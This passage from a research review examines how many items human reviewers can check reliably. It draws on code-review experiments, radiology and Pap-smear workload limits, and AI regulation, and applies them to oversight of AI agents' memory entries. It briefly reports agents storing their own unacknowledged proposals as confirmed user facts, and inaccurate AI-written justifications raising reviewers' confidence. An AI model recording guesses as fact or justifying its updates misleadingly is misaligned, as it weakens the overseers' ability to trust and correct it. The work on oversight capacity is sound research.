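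## Controlled experiments on people reviewing changes

Researchers plant known defects in a change and randomly assign each person a short or long version to review. This spreads experts, fast readers and tired people across both groups, and the long version doesn't come with a tighter deadline or a harder feature, as it might in ordinary work. If people with the long version still catch fewer defects, by more than chance would explain, the length is the likely cause. Because the researchers know how many defects there were, they can also calculate the probability of detection, which company records rarely allow. They can draw this kind of causal conclusion only about what they randomize. In the main experiment on change size, the researchers randomized the order of the parts but not the size.

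### Small and large changes

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor written in Java. The researchers planted most of the defects, which ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program hang. Participants worked in a browser with no time limit.

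On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the two large ones. Some defects are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared one kind that occurred in both sizes of change, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) noticed it. The longest change contained two such defects, and between 32% and 40% of participants noticed each one, depending on the defect and on when they did the review. All four p-values were at most 0.006, so differences this large would be unlikely by chance alone.

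But everyone reviewed the small change first, because it doubled as a warm-up, so tiredness could have contributed to the drop. It is probably not the main reason, since people caught the swapped arguments about as often in their second large review as in their first. Reading speed is a more serious problem, as the average times show.

| Change | Visible lines | Reviewing time | Time per line | Defects found |
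|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 16 seconds | 59% of 3 |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 7 seconds | 35% of 10 |
| Large, reorganised code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% of 9 |

Participants chose their own pace, and read the small change at about 220 lines an hour and the longest at more than 1,200. Baum and colleagues accept that faster reading or lower motivation, and not only mental overload, could explain the result. The experiment confirms that people catch a smaller share of the defects in large changes, but it doesn't show that they would still do so if they spent the same time on each line.

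The number of defects that reviewers found per hour also fell, from 15.7 to 9.5. It would have stayed the same if reviewers generally found defects at a fixed hourly rate, as the Cisco reviewers did. But the large changes contained more sound code per defect, which would slow down even a perfectly alert reader. Most agents' memory stores presumably contain far more good entries than bad ones, so their reviewers would be slowed down in the same way.

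The result on reviewer load is more reliable, because the researchers did randomise which large change came first. On average, participants spent 30 minutes on the first and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. They had been reviewing for less than 40 minutes on average when they started the second, well under the programmers' rule of thumb of 60 to 90 minutes. The time fell less among the 16 developers who took part in a quiet room at their own company, so some of the online volunteers may simply have wanted to finish. Someone who checks an agent's notes as a side duty is probably more like the volunteers.

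### Defects that span two places

A reviewer can spot swapped arguments only by comparing the call with the function's definition elsewhere in the code. Researchers call such defects "delocalised". Comparing two places takes working memory, the short-term storage people use to combine pieces of information. Baum and colleagues measured working memory in 45 of the participants with a test in which people remember letters while doing sums.

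People with higher memory scores found more of the delocalised defects, but the rank correlation was modest, at 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.019). For all other defects it was practically zero. A high score seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalised defects but didn't guarantee it. The time people spent was a stronger predictor than their memory score.

This finding should also apply to prose, because people have the same working memory whatever they are reading. Two conflicting entries in an agent's memory are a delocalised defect, and in a long store the reviewer usually can't see both on the screen at once.

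An obvious remedy is to show related items together. Baum and colleagues tested this by giving participants the parts of each large change in a helpful or an unhelpful order. In the most promising comparison, with 18 participants, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour with the helpful order and 5.5 with the unhelpful one, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The other two comparisons showed no clear difference. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but got only 50, so the question is still open. Displaying an old entry beside the new one that might contradict it takes so little effort that it seems worth doing anyway.

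### Splitting a mixed change

A memory consolidation typically mixes several kinds of edit, which someone could separate before review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of separation on code changes with 28 developers and graduate students.

The participants first got to know a small arcade game, about 3,000 lines of Java, by adding features to it. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files. The change combined new behaviour for one of the game's enemies with a reorganisation of code that all the enemies shared, and it contained three planted defects. One group of 14 received it as a single pull request, and the other 14 received it as two, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganisation. The researchers balanced the groups for experience and then drew lots.

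| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median reviewing time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Both groups also understood the purpose of the change equally well. The experiment was too small to prove that splitting makes no difference. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval from 26 percentage points fewer defects found to 12 points more. Still, both groups had the same amount to read and spent about the same time on it, so if detection depends only on time per line, they should have caught about the same share.

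Only the false alarms differed significantly, and that difference is based on seven remarks in total. The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. In screen recordings, people with separate pull requests opened more of the related files before commenting, which plausibly explains the difference. If the same holds for memory, splitting a consolidation would keep reviewers from wrongly rejecting some good entries but wouldn't help them catch more bad ones.

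A change of 100 lines is also not very large. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that mixed changes may do more harm when a reviewer has to get through many of them in a day, which is much closer to supervising a busy agent.

### The end of the list

Most reviewers start at the top of the list of files. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined whether this makes reviewers more likely to miss defects further down. They gave 106 people a change consisting of five Java files, each about 50 lines long, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. They chose at random which defect went in which file, and did not tell participants that the change contained defects.

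In one defect, the program left out customers at membership level 2, although a comment in the code said levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 43. Fregnan and colleagues report it as 64% lower odds, which sounds larger because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't.

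The other defect was a missing "break" command, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. Here 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that chance could easily produce. Position may still matter for such defects, because the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 28 points, which includes the 25-point gap. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them later said that position had not affected whether they found the forgotten case.

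Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed the data and found that listing a defect first helped reviewers find it as much as three years of Java experience did. The statistical model still explained almost none of the variation in which reviewers found which defects. These results are compatible because the 25-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. A single reviewer would never notice this effect, but an organisation that reviews thousands of entries would miss many more defects at the ends of its lists than at the beginnings.

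Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller gap in pull requests, but their measure was too crude for their result to contradict the other one.

Attention tends to fade along a list, so the position effect should also apply to memory entries, at least in long lists. It probably won't fade over five one-line notes, which take about a minute to read. For a list of 60, software could put the riskiest entries first, or give a second reviewer the list in reverse. Shuffling the entries would spread the risk of being overlooked evenly but separate entries that a reviewer ought to compare, so it would be better to group related entries and shuffle the groups.

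### Judging what an AI wrote

In all three experiments, people reviewed ordinary program code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, instead used assertions, which are closer to memory entries. An assertion is a short statement that must be true of a program's result every time it runs, such as that a list is sorted and has no duplicates. The assertions came from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten of them, along with the program and a description of what it should do, and judged whether each was correct.

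The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their judgements were only a little better than guessing. Someone guessing at random would have rejected about half of the correct assertions as well as half of the incorrect ones, whereas the programmers rejected only 26% of the correct ones.

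Such error rates would cause a lot of trouble in a memory store where most entries are fine. If 5 of 100 entries are bad and a reviewer performs like these programmers, the reviewer will catch two or three of the bad entries and throw out about 25 good ones. That reviewer would probably soon become reluctant to reject anything. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so the programmers might also behave differently if errors were rare.

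Ten more developers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared the assertion with the description phrase by phrase, which helps explain why they missed errors that were consistent with the wording. A reviewer who finds "skip the payment tests" in both the entry and the transcript could likewise approve the entry without noticing the word "today".

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them, but the comments didn't improve people's judgement overall. Inaccurate comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones (p = 0.037), and they raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment. The 42% reduction is only just significant, but together the two results are a reason to be wary of letting an agent justify its own memory updates to reviewers.

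Two other experiments on AI-written material measured how readily people accepted it rather than how accurately they judged it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave longer explanations. The researchers didn't vary whether its advice was right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) studied comments in AI-generated JavaScript and measured whether programmers adopted the code.

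The recent experiments vary the explanation rather than the amount of material or the time allowed. The closest evidence on volume is Kaufman and Murali's remark that they chose ten assertions per person because participants in a small pilot with different numbers of assertions began to lose attention after ten. The final version took 45 to 60 minutes, or about five minutes per assertion. Ten difficult entries in a sitting is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the pilot's figures weren't published, so it can't support anything firmer.

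### From code to memory entries

Finding the missing "break" requires knowing how Java moves from one case to the next, and finding swapped arguments requires following values through a program. Most memory entries require no such analysis. A person can read "Redis runs on port 6380" in two seconds, so reading speeds for code probably underestimate how fast someone can read the words of an entry.

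However, code reviewers usually have more to check against than people reviewing memory entries do. A comment just above the line with the forgotten discount stated the correct rule, yet 39% of reviewers missed the mistake even when that file came first. Someone who reads the Redis note without its source session has nothing comparable to check it against. Prose entries are therefore not necessarily easier to review just because they are easier to read.

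The closest thing to an experiment on memory review is *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first interviewed 12 developers. Most rarely read their growing instruction files in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent was following. The researchers then built a system in which the agent proposes memories and reports which ones it is using, and the developer approves, edits or limits them.

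In the main study, 132 participants each worked on two projects, with two sessions per project. They used MemoSync, or a memory that the agent managed automatically, or instruction files that they maintained themselves. Those with MemoSync did better at the programming tasks, and on average their beliefs about what the agent remembered matched its actual memory best. They also checked and corrected much more, without reporting a heavier workload.

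This is good news for human review, since it suggests that developers find the work tolerable. But Zhang and colleagues compared entire systems, so their results can't separate the benefit of approving entries from the benefit of seeing which ones the agent was using. Their comparison also doesn't show how many entries a person can check in an hour. No published experiment appears to have tested how the share of bad memory entries, prompts or standing rules that people catch depends on the number of entries or the time they have.

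### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would need memory entries that the researchers already know to be true or false. In the *MemAudit* benchmark (Yu and Wang, 2026), an agent helps simulated users, each with a hidden set of facts and preferences, and software then compares the agent's memory with that set. No people review the entries, but the same procedure could produce realistic entries of known accuracy, together with the sessions they came from.

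The researchers would then plant defects of the kinds that agents produce, such as one-off exceptions saved as rules, lost qualifiers, and conflicts with older entries. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports another kind, in which the agent saves a proposal as confirmed information. In tests of two personal agents, this happened to between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged. An entry such as "The user wants Redis for caching" could be only the agent's own suggestion, and a reviewer could not tell from the wording.

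Lots would decide how many entries each participant reviews in a sitting and how long each entry stays on the screen. Baum and colleagues let participants set their own pace, which is why size and speed changed together in their experiment. Software can enforce the pace instead, much as researchers have done with radiologists. Two numbers of entries and two speeds would give sittings of these lengths:

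| Entries in the sitting | 30 seconds per entry | 2 minutes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 40 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of speed, and comparing the rows would show the effect of a longer list at the same speed. Comparing the two 20-minute sittings would show how much worse a reviewer does with four times as many entries in the same amount of time. A random half of each of the four groups would also get the source sessions. Each participant would see the entries in a different random order so that the researchers could also measure the effect of an entry's position.

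The results should include good entries that people wrongly reject. They should also be reported separately for each kind of defect, because giving reviewers more time without the source session will probably help them catch conflicts but not lost qualifiers. A later version should use participants' own sessions from a week earlier, because developers checking their coding agent's notes will usually have been present when it wrote them.

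The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. One of Baum and colleagues' participants remarked on how rarely they saw code that bad, so a realistic test should have few defects, perhaps one in every ten entries. To have the usual 80% chance of telling a detection probability of 75% from one of 60%, researchers need about 150 judgements of defective entries in each condition. A ten-entry sitting would contain one defect, so those sittings alone would need about 150 people, more than took part in any of the experiments on code or in the MemoSync study. The 40-entry sittings would need fewer people, since each person would judge four defects, but more than a quarter as many, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

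## Medical screening: reading speed, daily caps and rules for software that changes

In a pilot study published in 2015, five radiologists read CT scans at two speeds, a kind of experiment that memory review still lacks. Researchers first timed the radiologists at their usual work. Each radiologist then reported on 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and on another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed.

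At normal speed, 6 of the 60 reports (10%) contained a major miss. At double speed, 16 of 60 (27%) did, and four of the five radiologists did worse. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.032), but with so few reports the true gap could be about 3 to 30 percentage points. Everyone read 12 scans at each speed, so the amount of material can't explain the difference, as it could in Baum and colleagues' experiment with code. The figures are shares of reports with a major miss, not shares of abnormalities noticed, so they can't be used as detection probabilities.

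Evidence from ordinary work is less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which CT reports with discrepancies had taken an average of 25.8 minutes and control reports 25.0. The sample had only 27 CT exams, and reporting times varied so much that the comparison could have missed a difference of several minutes. Radiologists also spend longer on difficult scans, where mistakes are more likely, and this could hide the effect of haste.

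*Computed tomographic colonography* partly avoids that problem by comparing radiologists by how long they spent on scans they judged normal. In 4,862 bowel scans, slower radiologists found slightly more polyps, with a 16% increase in reading time associated with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. These radiologists already spent an average of half an hour on a normal scan, so there may have been little left to find with more time.

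### Scans per shift and hours per shift

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven years of brain and spine scans at a large American hospital. Colleagues of the radiologists who read the scans had found 643 errors, or 2.36 per thousand scans.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
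| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more (few shifts) | 2.07 |

The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. They found these numbers by searching for the cutoffs that best separated low error rates from high ones, and the results changed with the number of cutoffs they searched for. The data support reading fewer scans, but they don't show that attention fails after exactly 26. The analysis also didn't adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours.

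Two of the paper's headline figures are too high. The error rate at 67 to 90 scans was 2.26 times the rate at 19 or fewer, so it was 126% higher, not 226%. Cutting the overall rate to the level of the quietest shifts would remove 43% of the errors, not 57%.

Other studies compare shifts that contained an error with shifts that didn't. Murphy's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports averages of 46.58 scans on shifts with an error and 34.09 on shifts without one. But a radiologist who reads 60 scans has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one who reads 30, so shifts with errors would be busier even if the risk per scan never changed. If the number of scans varied between shifts with a standard deviation of about 21, this effect alone would produce the whole gap. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes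 a Dutch finding that radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error, and the same objection applies. An organisation that looks back at the days when bad memory entries got through will also find that they were busy, so it should compare errors per entry, as Ivanovic and colleagues compared errors per scan.

Research on shift length is inconsistent. According to the review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Yet in one comparison it cites, the rate of major discrepancies was nearly the same by day (0.13%) and overnight (0.14%). The gap was wider for MRI and scans of blood vessels, at 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight.

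In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The night shift handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 on the day shift. The hospital also limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Either the lighter load or the rest could explain the result.

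Working speed can also depend on volume. In a survey reported in *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, staff who handled more CT scans a week spent less time on each person screened (r = −0.40). The paper suggests that they had become more efficient, but they may also have been hurrying. Some professional bodies therefore limit the number of scans read per hour. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a 2012 British guideline of up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, with no more than two complex ones, and a 2022 Japanese guideline of up to four. The American College of Radiology has no such guideline.

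### The legal limit on cervical smears

US law has limited one kind of medical checking for decades. In a cervical smear test, or Pap test, a screener looks through a microscope at cells from the cervix and decides whether any are abnormal. The federal regulation, as it stands in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, works as a throttle with several parts:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory.
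- Those 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and anyone who screens for less time gets a proportionally lower maximum.
- The laboratory sets a personal limit for each screener, based on measured performance, and reassesses it at least every six months.
- A second qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the cervical cases that a screener judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The selection is random but must include some patients at higher risk.
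- The laboratory records how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

For someone who screens for part of a day,

*maximum slides* = *hours spent screening* × 100 / 8,

which gives 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes each. A person with four hours may examine 50 slides. This closes the gap in a simple daily count, which would let someone rush through 100 slides before lunch.

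A supervisor checks every cervical slide that a screener finds abnormal, so patients with a negative result are the most exposed to one person's mistake. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory rechecks any of that patient's negative slides from the previous five years. A company could copy this by rechecking related approvals whenever a bad memory entry causes harm.

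The 10% check catches few mistakes directly. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, cite an estimate that a second look finds only 30% of missed cases. At that rate, a laboratory that rechecks a random tenth of its negative slides will catch about 3 of every 100 misses before sending out results. The check is more useful for measuring each screener's performance, which the regulation uses to set personal limits.

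The law that introduced the cap dates from 1988, the year after a Wall Street Journal investigation described "Pap mills" in November 1987 (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Before then, some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing, but she considered workload limits one of the main reasons that quality had improved.

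Robert Bredt, a regional commissioner for the College's accreditation programme, estimated that laboratories set the personal limit of 95% to 99% of screeners at the legal maximum. He had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding a limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had gone over 100 slides but often forgot to divide by the hours worked. Software that shows memory entries to a reviewer could easily avoid this weakness by counting and timing them automatically. The drift towards the maximum is harder to prevent, because a manager with a backlog has an incentive to treat the limit as the normal workload.

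### Evidence that 100 slides is too many

In *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011) reviewed research on sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides that a screener catches. When screeners examined slides entirely by eye, sensitivity began to fall at workloads as low as 30 slides a day, less than a third of the legal maximum. Renshaw and Elsheikh also warned that individual screeners probably differ a great deal.

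Elsheikh and colleagues observed the decline as it happened. Three screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and then aimed to go about 15% faster still for two weeks. The screeners used an imaging system that picks out 22 spots on each slide for them to check, and they examined the whole slide only if something seemed wrong.

The screeners' average rose from 88 slides a day to 118, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. They judged 10.4% of slides abnormal in the first phase. The paper gives 8.3% for the last phase, but its counts for the three individuals add up to 8.6%. Using those counts, the p-value for the decline is about 0.02 instead of the reported value below 0.001, which still makes the decline larger than chance would usually produce. Colleagues who rescreened every slide found 11 missed cases from the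 first phase and 21 from the last.

The phases involved different patients and always came in the same order, so tiredness may have built up over the eight weeks. A second laboratory with a different imaging system saw a similar decline. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) reports that three screeners there went from 77 slides a day to 114, and the share they judged abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

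In interviews afterwards, Elsheikh and colleagues' screeners said they had kept up by ignoring subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide, and two had used a timer. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The researchers had stressed that the speeds were not quotas, but the screeners still treated them as quotas. Someone reviewing a queue of memory entries could easily do the same, first skipping the optional step of opening the source session.

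The American Society of Cytopathology responded in 2011 with a recommended average of no more than 70 slides a day for image-assisted screening. It also recommended no more than seven hours of screening in a shift, with compulsory breaks. Three other professional societies endorsed this. The 70 isn't directly comparable with the legal 100 for slides examined by eye, because a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected spots and as one and a half if a full examination follows. With 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second, a screener would handle 100 actual slides and reach the limit:

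80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70.

Elsheikh (2015) adds that the society meant 70 as a ceiling on a laboratory's average, not on an individual.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved up to 200 image-only slides a day. Some of the trial data behind that figure came from screeners who worked only four or five hours, with their results scaled up to eight. One screener's rate of 230 a day came from 4.2-hour days. In the 2012 presentation, Elsheikh calculated that 200 slides a day allows 144 seconds per slide, of which handling and computer work take 91. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 spots, or 2.4 seconds each. Memory review has a similar overhead. If a reviewer has one minute per entry and needs 45 seconds to find the right passage in an old session, 15 seconds remain to decide whether the entry is correct.

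The federal maximum is still 100 slides a day, although some states set lower limits. Paxton gives 80 a day for California. New York's proposed laboratory standards, in the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), set a limit of 80 cervical slides in 24 hours over at least eight hours of work, which allows six minutes each. Moriarty advised Paxton to choose the sensitivity first. If a laboratory wants 95% and its screeners achieve that at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. That approach seems right for memory entries too, since it doesn't require borrowing a number from another field.

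### When defects are rare

Only about 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer, so a radiologist may look at hundreds of normal ones in a row. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity causes misses. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening. This raised the share with cancer to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

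Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers, and all six found seven that had been missed in the clinic. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the normal cases, compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance.

People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report something. But the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases weren't real patients, which might have made them less careful, but also that researchers were testing them. Purely experimental evidence avoids this problem. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of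 the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The effect also appears in email screening. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that both a heavy load of email and a low share of phishing messages can affect how people classify emails. Participants' detection was near chance throughout, and they were overconfident. In a separate experiment with 300 simulated office emails, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

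A reviewer whose queue is mostly sound entries will therefore probably miss a larger share of the bad ones than the same person would in a test full of errors. Admission tests contribute to this problem because they remove the obvious defects, which makes the remaining ones rarer. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 updates, of which 100 are defective. If the reviewer misses 16% of the defects, the rate in the visual search experiment at a prevalence of one in ten, 16 bad entries get through. If a program first removes 90 of the 100, about 1% of the remaining entries are defective, and the reviewer may miss 30% of those ten, letting three through. The program still helps a great deal, but three is nearly twice the 1.6 expected if the reviewer's miss rate stayed at 16%.

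Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or the audit will overestimate the reviewer's detection probability. In the mammography study, readers caught 70% of cancers in the clinic, but an audit in which half the cases were cancers would have suggested 88%. Evans and colleagues propose regularly auditing readers by slipping known cases into their routine work. If a reviewer sees 40 memory entries a day and one in a hundred is planted, a working year gives about 100 tests, enough to estimate the detection probability to within about nine percentage points. The software must keep planted entries out of the memory store even if the reviewer approves them.

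### How a slide differs from a memory entry

Screening slides and checking memory entries both require a long series of short judgements. Most items are fine and nobody notices a miss at the time, so the evidence on how haste, fatigue and rare faults affect screeners is relevant to memory review. The exact figures don't transfer, because a screener looks for a visual pattern and a memory reviewer checks a statement.

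A screener with more time is more likely to see any abnormal cells on a slide, but more time with a memory entry won't reveal a missing qualifier unless the reviewer also reads the source session. Memory entries can also conflict with each other, while slides are separate cases that don't need to be checked for conflicts. A limit modeled on the smear rule would need to allow time for reading the source session and related entries.

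Memory entries are also harder to count than slides because they vary much more, from a port number to a ten-step procedure. Even for slides, counting rules were unclear. The FDA approved the first imaging system for smears in 2003, and inspectors and laboratories counted its slides differently until the agency clarified the rule in 2010. Renshaw and Elsheikh found that, with one imaging system, the number of slides multiplied by the share that were abnormal predicted sensitivity better than the number of slides alone. A company could similarly give more weight to entries that require a reviewer to open a transcript.

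A daily cap is easier to lower for memory review than for smear tests, because a developer can configure an agent to save fewer notes. A laboratory can't reduce the number of women who need the test, so a lower cap means hiring more screeners or letting results wait.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators also limit how medical software may change. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is impractical for an image-reading program that the company wants to retrain every few months. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again.

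The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI devices recommends a plan in three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a plan might let a company retrain a fracture detector on images from more hospitals, provided the new version does at least as well on a reserved set of scans. It wouldn't let the company turn it into a tumour detector.

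The same approach could shorten a memory reviewer's queue. A company might let an agent update file paths and port numbers once a program has confirmed them against the code, but require a person to approve any rule about skipping tests or deleting data. The reviewer could then spend more time on the entries that can do the most damage.

A plan that covers everything an agent might save would be much harder to write. The maker of a fracture detector can specify the task and test each version on scans with known answers, but an agent's notes can be about anything, and few companies have a set of test tasks that would expose every bad rule. The FDA's approach also restricts the kinds of change allowed and the evidence they require, but it doesn't limit how many changes a person has to check each week, so it slows changes only to the extent that testing takes time.

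### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This rule suits planned retraining better than free-form notes, because a provider can hardly document in advance what an agent will write about a customer's project.

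Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operation. Agent memory can create such a loop if an agent saves its own suggestion as a confirmed fact and relies on it in the next session.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most uses of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, two people must separately verify a match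 before anyone acts on it.

The original timetable applied most of these obligations from 2 August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so a provider's deadline depends on that amendment. An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside the high-risk category in any case.

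None of these articles sets a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision. A company could give a trained overseer full authority to reject memory updates and still send that person 500 a day. The American smear rule is narrower, but an inspector can check its limits on slides and hours.

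## Companies where AI agents multiplied the changes to review

When software firms gave their developers coding agents, the amount of code waiting for review grew much faster than the time people had to read it. Developers submit code for review as pull requests, which Meta calls diffs. Firms adopted agents at different times, so economists can compare those that already had them with those that didn't. An agent's memory could put reviewers under similar pressure, since writing another note takes the agent almost no effort.

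### Hundreds of firms before and after adopting agents

The largest comparison is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The November version covers 445 million work events, such as code submissions, closed tasks and calendar entries, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The November figures below come from a summary by the software writer Chris Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

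The economists compare each firm's change after adopting agents with the change at other firms over the same months. Suppose approval takes 10 hours on average at two firms. One adopts agents and its average rises to 18 hours, while the other's rises to 12. The economists would attribute six of the eight extra hours to the agents, because the first firm's average would probably have risen by two hours anyway, as the second firm's did.

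This works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of the purchase depends on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm under pressure to ship faster might both buy sooner and push its developers harder. Some of the estimated effect would then come from the pressure.

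| Outcome after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

Reviewers also sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The estimate for finished tasks is the least settled. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12%, but their November estimate is higher than that. The firms and months in the data had changed, so the exact percentages may well change again. In both versions, the amount of code rose far more than the number of finished tasks.

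Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much reading, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Chen and Stratton estimate that work on reviewing rose by 43.4% while work on coding fell by 22.7%. Because the number of lines rose by 44%, reviewers would have spent about as much time on each line as before. But none of the data sources records reading time directly, so this is weaker evidence than a measured review rate.

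The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes. The number of defects that get through is *N* × *q* × (1 − *p*), so if *N* rises by 35.7% and that number stays the same, *q* × (1 − *p*) must fall by 26%. For example, if reviewers used to catch 60% of defective changes and agents raised the defective share from 5% to 7%, reviewers would now have to catch 79%.

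More comments and more revisions fit that explanation. It's also possible that bugs in recent code haven't surfaced yet, that automatic tests caught them, or that busy teams record bugs less carefully. A result that isn't significant also doesn't rule out a modest rise. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, but one of the 21 engineers they interviewed said AI-written code had caused outages, after which the company required a senior developer to approve such changes.

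### Three times as many lines at Meta

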